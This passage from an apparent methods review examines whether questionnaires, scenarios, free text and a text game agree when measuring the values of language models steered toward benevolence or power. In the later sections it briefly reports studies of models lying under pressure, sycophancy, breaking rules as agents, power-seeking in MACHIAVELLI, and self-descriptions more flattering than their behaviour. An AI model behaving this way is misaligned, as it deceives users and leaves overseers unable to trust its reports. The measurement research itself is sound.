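With strengths of 0, 1 and 2, V is 0.67 and the correlation is 0.14. With strengths of 0, 4 and 8, V is 10.67 and the correlation is 0.73. The model, the instruments and the effect of each unit of steering are the same in both cases. A researcher could turn apparent disagreement into apparent agreement by testing more extreme settings.

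Campbell and Fiske warn about the same problem in samples of people who differ too little on a trait. They consider it more serious when the range is narrower for some traits than for others. This would happen in a steering study if researchers steered benevolence at strengths up to 8 but power only up to 2. Benevolence would then appear better measured simply because it had been steered more strongly. Using the same strengths for every target reduces the problem but may not remove it, since a strength of 4 can move one value much further than another.

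It therefore makes sense to report the shift per unit of strength next to the correlation, for example "0.2 points per unit on the PVQ and 6 percentage points per unit in the scenarios". In the example above, the shift per unit is the same for the narrow range and the wide one. It also shows the size of the effect, which a correlation does not. If the share of benevolent scenario choices rose by a tenth of a percentage point per unit with almost no noise, it could correlate nearly perfectly with the PVQ score even though the change would be too small to notice in use.

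The shift per unit describes the data well only while the effect is roughly proportional to steering strength, and a model's score will stop rising near the top of the PVQ scale. The units also differ between ways of steering. Doubling the strength of a steering vector has no exact equivalent in a prompt, where the closest may be replacing "very" with "extremely". Researchers should calculate the shift per unit separately for each way of steering and show the scores at each strength.

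For a single model, scores and shifts are interchangeable in the matrix, because the unsteered score is the same constant in every row. When several models share a matrix, however, two instruments' scores could correlate merely because the instruments agree on which models were more benevolent before steering. Using shifts removes these starting differences, and using a separate matrix for each model is safer still.

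Thirty configurations is also a very small sample. If the configurations are treated as independent, the correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.49 to 0.86, which includes the 0.80 it was supposed to exceed. The true interval is probably wider, since two wordings of the same prompt are not really independent. Marsh and colleagues criticize the original criteria for having no significance tests and for mixing real relationships with measurement error. Their alternative uses several items per score to estimate what the correlations would be without the error, then tests each criterion formally. But they demonstrate it on data from 18,047 students, and thirty configurations would almost certainly be too few for it.

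### Neighbouring values should correlate

The second and third criteria allow different values to correlate. Neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as benevolence and universalism, should correlate both within one instrument and across two. If the universalism score never changed when benevolence rose, that would be a reason to doubt the instrument.

Related traits make discrimination harder to show, even for good instruments. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits. Assertiveness and talkativeness were among the best-measured traits, but self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of talkativeness (0.48) than with their ratings of assertiveness (0.46). Campbell and Fiske had expected the two traits to be related, but had also expected psychologists to be able to tell them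 apart.

In the steering example, a cross-instrument correlation of 0.60 between benevolence and universalism would be compatible with the 0.72 between the two benevolence scores. If it also reached 0.72, the instruments might only be detecting a general concern for others. Campbell and Fiske recommend including at least two traits that should be independent. On Schwartz's circle, security and self-direction are both roughly a quarter of the way round from benevolence, so their correlations with it should be fairly close to zero. A good set of values for an MTMM study would include benevolence, one of these two, universalism as a neighbour and power as an opposite. The fourth criterion is especially useful with this set, because the theory predicts that one value will correlate positively with benevolence, one near zero and one negatively, and both instruments should reproduce that order.

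### Correcting for unreliability

The correction for random error in the comparison of the SVS and the PVQ divided the observed correlation by a cap, the highest value anyone could expect if both instruments measured exactly the same thing:

√(rel₁ × rel₂)

where rel₁ and rel₂ are their reliabilities. If the PVQ has a reliability of 0.8 and the scenarios 0.5, the cap is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then be close to the best possible result, while the same 0.55 between two instruments with reliabilities of 0.95 would leave much more room for real disagreement.

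This can distort the comparison with same-instrument correlations. Noisy scenarios lower the agreement between the scenarios and the PVQ but don't affect the correlations within the PVQ, so the PVQ's method effect looks larger than it is. In the small matrix, dividing the 0.72 by its cap of 0.88 gives a corrected correlation of 0.81. The 0.80 between PVQ benevolence and PVQ power becomes 0.88, so benevolence still fails the third criterion. If the scenarios' reliability had been 0.5, the same underlying agreement would have given an observed correlation of only 0.55, and the failure would have looked much worse.

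*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) applied this correction to language models, comparing 25 models' self-descriptions with 151 people's ratings of what the models wrote. The human ratings of the five traits had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so the highest possible correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. For verbosity, correcting for error in both measures raised the observed correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. For guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse requests, the correction only changed −0.14 to −0.18. Unreliability can therefore explain a modest correlation but not one near zero. The corrected figure for verbosity is also uncertain, because the confidence interval around the observed 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

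Reliability also depends on the range of strengths. In the earlier example with strengths of 0, 1 and 2, each instrument has a reliability of 0.14, so their correlation of 0.14 is the highest that reliability allows. Correcting for unreliability would show perfect agreement with either range. In practice, a few dozen configurations are too few to estimate such a low reliability precisely enough to trust the corrected correlation.

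### Correcting for built-in trade-offs

Ipsative scores, such as those from best-worst scaling, need another adjustment. Because they always have the same total, the total has a variance of zero. The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances and all the covariances between them. If k values each have variance s² and the average covariance between two values is c, then

ks² + k(k − 1)c = 0

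Dividing c by s² gives the average correlation between two values:

c / s² = −1 / (k − 1)

For ten values this is −0.11, and for four it is −0.33. These correlations appear even if the values are psychologically unrelated, so the neutral point for judging whether two values go together in a ten-value best-worst task is about −0.11. A correlation of −0.15 between benevolence and power would be little evidence that they are opposed, and a correlation of 0.05 between benevolence and universalism is a bit more positive than it looks when compared with zero. The formula assumes that all ten scores vary equally, which will often be false when a model is steered toward one value. The −0.11 is therefore a benchmark for the average correlation, not a correction to subtract from each one.

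With two values the formula gives −1. If every scenario offers one benevolent action and one that serves power, the power score is always the total minus the benevolence score. Such an instrument measures only one trait, even though it reports two scores, so it can't support an MTMM analysis by itself.

Ipsative scores also make the second criterion easier to pass. Suppose benevolence correlates at 0.60 between the PVQ and a best-worst task with ten values. The best-worst scores sum to zero, so if they vary equally, their correlations with PVQ benevolence must also sum to zero. The correlations with the other nine values therefore average −0.60/9, or about −0.07. The gap of 0.67 between the same-value correlation and this average follows from arithmetic alone. The informative comparison is with individual values, especially universalism, which theory predicts will correlate positively with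 benevolence.

Subtracting a model's average rating from its PVQ scores creates almost the same constraint, because the corrected scores then have a nearly fixed total. In the small matrix, that subtraction would probably remove much of the 0.80 correlation between benevolence and power. The correction is still sensible, but if a study reports only corrected scores, readers can't tell how large the method effect was. Reporting the matrix before and after the subtraction would let them see it.

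### Two questionnaires, 18 models

No published study appears to have used this design on models steered toward values. The two most relevant studies measured personality.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). Both measure the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. A peer-reviewed version of the paper later appeared as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

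The rows of their matrix were 1,250 versions of the prompt, which combined 50 short self-descriptions, with details such as "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. For each model, they correlated the two questionnaires' scores for a trait across all the versions. They then subtracted the trait's absolute correlations with the other traits from this correlation, and required the differences to average at least 0.40.

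| Model | Average correlation for the same trait | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 70B (not trained to follow instructions) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the gap matters. Its two questionnaires agreed slightly better than those of Llama 2-Chat 70B, but different traits also correlated at about 0.56 on average, which left a gap of 0.28. This may be because a prompt ending that encouraged high ratings on one questionnaire would have encouraged them on the other too. Llama 2-Chat 70B missed the threshold by 0.01, although it met the second criterion, which requires only that each of the five same-trait correlations be the largest in its row and column.

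A fixed gap would suit Schwartz's values less well. Suppose benevolence correlates across two instruments at 0.85 with itself, 0.60 with universalism and −0.60 with power. These correlations all fit the theory, but the calculation uses absolute correlations, so both gaps are 0.25 and benevolence fails the test.

It is also debatable whether two questionnaires with rating scales count as two methods. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar procedures (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). The two questionnaires are near the reliability end, so a correlation of 0.90 between them is weak evidence that either would agree with a scenario-based measure.

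In a second set of experiments, Serapio-García and colleagues steered the models with prompts that set a trait to one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers such as "extremely". For eleven of twelve models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the IPIP-NEO score was 0.80 or higher. The steered models would have been ideal for an MTMM study, but the researchers gave them only one questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO. They had also matched the adjectives to the traits and subtraits it measures, so its scores were likely to reflect the steering.

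### Self-report, choices and free text

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used methods that differ much more. They prompted models to act as a particular person and measured six narrow personality traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness. In the self-report, the model rated 18 statements about itself five times, in shuffled order. In the scenario test, it chose among actions in 30 situations, each action with a preset score. In the third method, a second model judged its free-text answers to 18 questions. All three methods produced scores from 1 to 5.

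One set of personas consisted of 75 public figures and fictional characters, each described in five ways, from the name alone to the name with an explicit list of traits. Each description went to four models, which gave 20 matrices, one for each combination of description type and model. Each matrix has six traits and three pairs of methods, so there are 18 tests per matrix and 360 in total. The average correlation between different methods for the same trait was 0.73.

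| Criterion | Share of the 360 tests that passed |
|---|---|
| Same-trait correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Higher than for different traits on different methods | 79% |
| Higher than for different traits on the same method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

So in nearly a third of the tests, two methods agreed about a trait but did not clearly distinguish it from the others. The failures were concentrated in certain traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination passed the second criterion in 33% of its tests and the third in only 18%. If value instruments passed every test for benevolence but failed most of them for universalism, a single overall verdict on the instruments would be wrong for both values.

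The researchers repeated the analysis with personas from ordinary chatbot conversations in two public collections. In the first, the average same-trait correlation was 0.69 and 75% of the tests passed all three criteria. In the second, the figures were 0.61 and 63%. The first collection had a lower average same-trait correlation than the public personas but a higher pass rate, which is another reason not to judge a matrix by its same-trait correlations alone.

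The public personas may also make agreement look easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues chose people and characters with many votes on a personality website, and their personalities may be unusually distinct. This would widen the range of scores, as extreme steering strengths do. The form of the prompt also mattered. Self-report and scenario choices for creative imagination correlated at 0.91 when the prompt listed the persona's traits outright, but between 0.48 and 0.59 with the other four descriptions. By analogy, a steering prompt that names benevolence may produce more agreement between instruments than one that only implies it.

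### Correlation and concordance

Zhang and colleagues report two measures of agreement. The usual Pearson correlation, r, ignores differences in average and spread. Lin's concordance coefficient takes them into account:

concordance = 2rsₓsᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (mₓ − mᵧ)²)

Here mₓ and mᵧ are the averages of the two sets of scores, and sₓ and sᵧ are their standard deviations. Suppose a persona rates itself 1, 3 and 5 on three traits, and the judge of its free text gives 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The order and relative distances are identical, so r is 1. But the judge's scores cover a much narrower range, so the concordance is only 0.47.

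For the public personas, the average correlation between self-report and free text was 0.71 and the average concordance was 0.59. In the second collection of conversations, the figures were 0.59 and 0.42. Which way of describing a persona scored best could also depend on whether correlation or concordance was used. For free text in that collection, the two measures' rankings of four kinds of description were unrelated (Kendall's τ = 0). If there were no ties, three of the six pairs were in the same order and three were reversed. The largest contrasts held on both measures; for example, a prompt with an explicit list of traits beat raw dialogue on each.

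Researchers studying steering also have to choose between correlation and concordance. Correlation shows whether two instruments respond to the same configurations, and concordance shows whether they register changes of the same size. But concordance needs a common scale, so the result will depend partly on how researchers convert PVQ points and scenario percentages.

### One model produces all the scores

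The main caveat in Zhang and colleagues' study is that the same model rates itself, makes the choices and writes the text. A response style common to all three tasks could raise the agreement between them. The second and third criteria would probably reveal a style that moved all six traits together, but one that affected only some traits could go unnoticed, such as a fixed stereotype of what an assertive person says and does.

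For the public personas, Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with personality ratings by the website's users. Scenario choices correlated at 0.80 with the model's self-report but only 0.57 with the users' ratings. For free text, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.52. Some of the difference may come from a shared style and some from the roughness of the ratings, which cover broad traits rather than the six narrow ones. The researchers say they can't separate the two causes.

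They suggest taking the self-report from a different model in future. That works for a persona, which any model can imitate, but not for steering, where the steered model is what researchers are studying. They can vary only things outside the model, such as the task format and who scores the answers. Using a second language model as judge may provide less independence than it appears to. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), though this was a single uncorrected test on 25 models. Having people score at least some of the free text would show whether the agreement depends on the judge.

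## Do the instruments agree about an unsteered model?

Two instruments can disagree about the unsteered model and still agree on the shift caused by steering, because subtracting the unsteered scores removes any constant gap between them. But if the instruments measure different things, there is little reason to expect their shifts to match.

### Ratings and prepared replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, made two kinds of value profile for eight open models. One came from the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21, with the answer options in both orders. The other came from the prepared replies in Value Portrait, which carry value tags based on people's ratings. The models did not rate these replies. Instead, the researchers gave each model the original question and calculated how likely it was to write each reply word for word. The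 score for a value c is

score(c) = (1 / |R_c|) × Σ log P(r | scenario)

R_c is the set of replies tagged with c, and P(r | scenario) is the probability that the model writes reply r to its question. Any particular paragraph-long reply is very improbable, so the logarithms are large negative numbers, and a score closer to zero means the replies are more likely. If three benevolence replies have log-probabilities of −60, −80 and −100, benevolence scores −80. Benevolence would rank above power if the power replies averaged −95.

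These scores have no common scale with ratings from 1 to 6, so Song and colleagues compared how each method ranked the ten values:

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and generation probabilities | PVQ-21 and generation probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
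| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The two questionnaires agree much better with each other than either does with the generation probabilities, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). The figures for single models are less informative because, with only ten values, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Only Qwen2.5-72B has a correlation that high between the PVQ-40 and the generation probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two questionnaires agree with each other about as poorly as they do with the generation probabilities.

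Agreement may be better at the top of the ranking. Song and colleagues also used NDCG, an index that gives the highest-ranked values more weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.91 between the two questionnaires and 0.81 between the PVQ-40 and the generation probabilities. However, the index is lenient, since one model's rankings of the Big Five traits scored 0.57 even though their correlation was −0.80, close to a complete reversal.

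### Ratings and chosen actions

A different scenario format gives a similar result. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people mostly ask for advice. Two language models each wrote ten possible actions for every post, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers divided the twenty actions into five questions with four options, each for a different value. A value's score is the share of all answers that went to it, minus the 10% expected from random choices.

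Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions and the PVQ-40. Their value profiles on the two instruments correlated at 0.32 on average, almost the same as the 0.31 in Song and colleagues' comparison. The models' scenario profiles were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, so they provide less evidence than ten independent models would. Treated as a single correlation across ten values, 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79.

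Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, used 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, instead of a Schwartz questionnaire. They measured a model's answer in three ways, using the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole answer, and ten sampled replies. They then had GPT-4-turbo write scenarios for each question, with two actions reflecting opposite answers. In one scenario about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the two actions are to prepare a room for them or to suggest a nearby assisted living facility.

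The models rated each action separately. The correlations between their survey answers and these ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, whichever way the researchers read the answers. Two Qwen models had the highest correlations, around 0.4, and some smaller models had no significant correlation or a negative one.

Part of this weakness may come from the scenarios. Someone who cares deeply about family could reasonably prefer the assisted living facility, and the researchers did not check every scenario themselves. The survey answers were also unstable. For some models, more than half could change depending on whether the researchers used the probability of the option's letter with or without a space before it. Shen and colleagues averaged over several prompts and option formats before calculating the correlations, which should remove some of this instability but probably not all.

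### Do models just recognize the expected answer?

The weak agreement has two main explanations. Questionnaires may mostly measure whether a model recognizes what an item is about and knows the approved answer. Alternatively, the scenario measures may be too noisy or may measure something other than values.

Song and colleagues tested the first explanation by looking at individual items. They calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in a model's item scores that the grouping by value explains. If a model gave all items for the same value the same score, but scored different values differently, η² would be 1. Random grouping also explains a little. For the PVQ-40, with 10 values and 40 items, the expected figure is

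(10 − 1) / (40 − 1) = 0.23

The actual average was 0.53, but for the generation probabilities it was about 0.04, no higher than for random grouping. So a model that is likely to write one benevolent reply is not noticeably more likely to write another.

The values that the questionnaire items measure are also much easier to identify. The researchers showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a value, and asked whether the item measured that value. They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect recognition. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for Value Portrait, which is close to chance. The PVQ-40 portrait of a man who wants to help the people around him is nearly a definition of benevolence. One Value Portrait item, about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, is tagged for agreeableness,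 but none of its words suggest that trait.

Being able to recognize an item does not prove that recognition causes the consistent answers. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote all the items of the PVQ-40 and the BFI-44, a Big Five questionnaire, to make their targets less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". If recognition produces the consistency, η² should fall:

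| Questionnaire | Recognition (F1) before and after | η² before and after | η² expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | 0.70, 0.63 | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.23 |
| BFI-44 | 0.85, 0.68 | 0.49, 0.24 | 0.09 |

On the BFI-44, rewriting the items removed a little over 60% of the consistency above chance, and consistency fell in all eight models (p = 0.004). On the PVQ-40, it removed about a third, and consistency fell in only five models (p = 0.078). The test was weaker for values because the models still recognized most of the rewritten PVQ items. Rewriting also brought the questionnaires somewhat closer to the Value Portrait profiles, as the recognition explanation predicts.

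*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides related evidence from questions about behaviour. It uses nine public evaluations, which cover lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent, among other things. One, on sycophancy, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer to a knowledge question when the user pushes back. The researchers calculated this rate for each subject, then had the model predict the rates. A good prediction gives higher figures for subjects where the model gives in more often.

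They tested nine distinct models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general":

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
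| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI systems in general (0.24 versus 0.28, a difference that is not statistically significant), so there is no sign of special self-knowledge. Larger, more recent models did no better at describing themselves, although the confidence interval does not rule out a small improvement. For harmful behaviours, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

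A questionnaire profile could arise in the same way, from a general idea of how AI assistants behave plus a tendency to flatter. But predicting rates is harder than filling in the PVQ. A person can sincerely value honesty without knowing when they are most likely to lie. The study therefore supports the first explanation only indirectly.

### Do the scenarios measure values?

Song and colleagues also checked whether the Value Portrait replies carry information about values. They replaced the models' probabilities with similarity ratings from participants held out for this check. The value tags then explained 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% for random grouping. The tags therefore carry some information, although some are probably accidental. But they explain very little of the variation even in people's ratings, so 8.4% (0.08) is a fairer standard for the models than the 0.53 from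 the PVQ-40.

The scoring formula may also add noise because, as printed, it doesn't correct for the length of a reply. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.5, a reply of 100 words has a log-probability of about −69 and one of 150 words about −104. Two equally benevolent replies could therefore get very different scores. People's ratings don't have this length penalty, so the check with held-out participants can't rule out this explanation. Dividing each reply's log-probability by its length, then comparing it only with the other four replies to the same question, would better test whether the models favour particular values.

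Huang and colleagues gave 47 people the PVQ-40 and a little over 100 of their scenario questions, and people's average profiles on the two instruments correlated at only 0.41. By comparison, the average profiles of Israeli students on the SVS and the PVQ correlated at 0.95. The gap between questionnaire and scenarios therefore also appears in people, and something about the scenarios probably contributes to it.

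Noise is unlikely to be the main cause. When Huang and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt, scores varied by an average of 2.5% on the scenarios and 9.3% on the PVQ-40. The scenario scores are stable, but they may reflect how attractive the options are. In one scenario, a separated father plans to introduce his three-year-old son to his new partner without consulting the mother. She could insist on being consulted about all future plans or propose a meeting to clarify their agreement. Many people would recommend the meeting whatever their values, because it is better advice.

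This would explain why all ten models had nearly the same profile, and why their average profile correlated at 0.99 with that of the human participants. Individual people differed from each other much more, but part of that difference is sampling error, because each person answered only roughly 100 questions, while nine of the ten models answered all 15,000.

The same study fits poorly with the first explanation. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the matching action, the models were right 88.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The options are therefore fairly transparent, at least to a model that knows which value to look for, but the scenario profiles still differ from the PVQ profiles. Recognizing a value isn't enough to make a model choose it when the alternatives are also reasonable.

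Both explanations are probably partly right. Questionnaire profiles seem to be neat partly because models recognize the items, though this is clearer for personality than for values. But the low correlations between questionnaires and scenarios are weaker evidence against the questionnaires than they first appear, because neither set of scenarios measures values cleanly.

### Free text and actual behaviour

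None of these scenario measures records what a model does when it can answer freely. Huang and colleagues had models choose among four actions, and Shen and colleagues had models rate actions that GPT-4-turbo had written. Song and colleagues describe their measure as lying between a questionnaire and unconstrained text.

To check that the prepared replies were plausible, they sampled ten replies to each question from the model and ranked them by probability together with the five prepared ones. The most probable prepared reply typically came fourth out of fifteen. If prepared replies were as probable as sampled ones, the best of the five would come between second and third on average. The prepared replies are therefore reasonably likely, but a model could still be more likely to give a reply that expresses a value in a way none of the five does.

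Contreras compared self-descriptions with free text, using traits drawn from the behaviour of language models instead of human psychology. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary prompts five times, for a total of 2,500 samples. The correlations are across models, so they show whether the models that describe themselves as most cautious are also the ones others rate most cautious. Averaged over five traits, self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

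Human raters and model judges agreed much better with each other, at 0.51, so there were real differences in behaviour to detect. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The result did not depend entirely on raters, since self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in the models' replies.

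This is stronger evidence against self-description than the comparisons with prepared replies, because it uses text the models wrote themselves. But the traits are not Schwartz's values, and 20 prompts are a small sample of behaviour. The same study also shows that changing the format alone can change the result. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 direct statements and five short scenarios. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07, although five scenarios may be too few for a reliable score.

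Behaviour in one set of situations may not predict behaviour in another either. Blandfort and Pawar had a model generate new scenarios from descriptions of their evaluations. The tested models' behaviour in these scenarios correlated with their behaviour in the original evaluations at only 0.14. If two sets of scenarios about the same behaviour correlate so weakly, a low correlation between one set and a questionnaire doesn't show that the questionnaire is the worse instrument.

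In an older study, *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared 17 models on self-report questionnaires, on ValueBench (a variant of such questionnaires), and on Generative Psychometrics for Values, which splits free text into short statements and scores each one for Schwartz's values. They examined how the values related to each other within each instrument, as in the fourth of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but did not correlate a value's scores across the three instruments.

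On the questionnaires and ValueBench, almost all the values correlated positively, including values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Ye and colleagues attribute this to some models' tendency to give high ratings or supportive answers to everything. Subtracting each model's average did not restore the circle. The free-text scores fitted the circle better. Four pairs of similar values from different theories had an average correlation of 0.57 for free text, 0.21 for the questionnaires and −0.01 for ValueBench. For benevolence and concern for others, however, ValueBench gave the highest correlation, 0.79, compared with 0.38 for free text.

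Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the better fit may come partly from the scoring model, which learned during training how values relate to each other. If it has learned that benevolence and power conflict, its scores may reflect that conflict even where the text shows none. The free-text scores could then fit Schwartz's theory better without being a better measure of the 17 models.

They also tested which instrument best predicted how models compared on a safety benchmark. Free text reached 85.6% accuracy, ValueBench 67.8% and self-report 56.7%. But the free text consisted of replies to prompts from the benchmark's own dataset, which gave it an advantage over the questionnaires. The comparison therefore doesn't show that free text would predict safety better in other settings.

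### Before and after instruction tuning

Song and colleagues also report a before-and-after comparison, which is closer to what a steering study does. They gave the PVQ-40 and Value Portrait to four base models and to an instruction-tuned version of each. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the original PVQ-40, η² rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on average, so the tuned models' answers depended more on the value behind each item. With the reworded items it stayed at 0.45. We would expect this pattern if the training had taught the models to give approved answers to items they recognize. The effect was smaller on reworded items in all four pairs, but with so few pairs even a unanimous result has a p-value of 0.0625.

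The two instruments also showed different shifts. Questionnaire scores for socially approved values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding Value Portrait scores rose in seven and fell in five. The researchers compared the patterns of change across the ten values using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The changes on Value Portrait were fairly similar from one pair of models to another, at 0.78. The similarity between the changes on Value Portrait and those on the PVQ-40 within the same pair was −0.10.

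Instruction tuning doesn't target any one of Schwartz's values, so this doesn't test steering. But the Value Portrait changes were too consistent to be noise, and they didn't resemble the changes on the questionnaire. Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they prompted models to adopt demographic personas.

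## Do the instruments agree when a model is steered toward a value such as benevolence?

Instruction tuning has no single target value, so it can't show whether instruments agree about one. To test that, researchers have to steer a model toward a particular value and then give it more than one instrument. Han and colleagues come closest. They applied the same steering vectors while a model filled in the PVQ, gave advice on dilemmas and rated the replies in Value Portrait. They also tested the benevolence and power vectors in a text-based game.

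### What the vectors contain

The intrinsic vectors come from replies the model wrote without a value prompt, and the prompted vectors come from replies it wrote with one. Han and colleagues draw each prompt at random from a set of 500, made by combining five templates with 100 versions of the value's definition.

The prompted benevolence vector comes from replies by a model with a benevolence prompt. It separates the replies that expressed benevolence from those that failed to, so it is not the difference between a model with the prompt and one without. The intrinsic vector makes the same contrast among replies from a model without a value prompt.

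To check what the vectors contain, the researchers compared them with another team's "persona vectors" for altruism and forgiveness. The measure was cosine similarity:

| Persona vector | Benevolence, intrinsic | Benevolence, prompted | Power, intrinsic | Power, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Forgiveness | 0.37 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.09 |

As expected, benevolence is closer to both traits than power is. But the prompted power vector also overlaps somewhat with altruism, which is surprising given what the two words mean. Like the prompted power vector, persona vectors come from persona-style prompts, so part of the overlap may reflect prompting in general.

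### Four tests of the same vectors

Steering had a large effect on PVQ scores. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at strength 4, the intrinsic vectors raised the target value's score by an average of 1.86 points in English, and the prompted vectors raised it by 2.44. Scores for free-text answers to the same portraits rose by about one point out of ten. In four other models, the English gains on the rating scale ranged from 0.85 to 2.11 points. At strength 5, the prompted vectors raised Qwen's average from 2.92 to 5.76 out of 6. Han and colleagues used both the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-RR, but their main results don't separate the two, so we can't tell from them whether the shorter and longer versions agree.

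The dilemmas are a quite different task, because the model has to write advice. GPT-4o generated 3,000 dilemmas on thirty topics, and the researchers discarded 27 as faulty. GPT-4o-mini then compared each steered reply with the unsteered one and judged which expressed the target value more, or called a tie. On average over the ten values, both kinds of vector strengthened the target value here too.

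The questionnaire and the free text appear to agree, but GPT-4o-mini both sorted the replies that define the steering vectors and judged the results. If it mistakes a warm tone for benevolence, the vector will add warmth and the judge will count that as success. Three other models used as judges showed the same general trend, but the judges agreed only moderately on individual comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). People agreed with GPT-4o-mini in 95% of the benevolence cases they checked and 92% of the power cases, but apparently on the simpler question of whether a single reply expresses the value.

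The judge's prompt also puts the unsteered reply first and the steered reply second. Unless the researchers also ran the comparisons in the reverse order, a judge with a slight bias toward the second reply would favour steering. The prompt that generated the dilemmas names the target value but not the value it should conflict with, so one benevolence dilemma may set Jake's welfare against a deadline and another against fairness to his colleagues.

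On Value Portrait, the steered model rated 284 items, and both kinds of vector again raised the average score. This is weaker evidence of agreement than a third instrument would normally provide, because Value Portrait shares the PVQ's rating scale and relies on the PVQ-21 for its value tags.

The game is the most independent of the four tests. In MACHIAVELLI, the model plays text adventures by choosing from a list of actions, and the benchmark records how much power it seeks and how many ethical violations it commits. Han and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the benevolence and power vectors and report the change relative to the unsteered model:

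| Game measure | Benevolence, intrinsic | Benevolence, prompted | Power, intrinsic | Power, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −3.2% | −3.1% | +6.6% | +11.3% |
| Ethical violations | −9.8% | −7.5% | +9.0% | +12.3% |

All eight changes are in the expected direction. Neither the PVQ nor GPT-4o-mini supplies these scores, so they are better evidence than the dilemmas are that the vectors affect more than the wording of a reply. The changes for benevolence are fairly small, though, and the table gives no confidence intervals or game scores. Game scores matter because a model that plays badly might gain little power and commit few violations without being any more benevolent.

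The instruments agree on the direction of the average shift, but it is unclear whether they agree on its size, because a gain in PVQ points, a win rate and a percentage change in violations have no common scale. The results for individual values can't be compared closely either, because the paper shows those from the PVQ, the dilemmas and Value Portrait only in graphs. Ten target values and two kinds of vector gave 20 configurations per model, enough for a small and rather imprecise MTMM matrix. The paper instead reports each instrument separately, so it is unknown whether the vectors with the largest PVQ gains also had the largest effects on advice.

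### Training a value down

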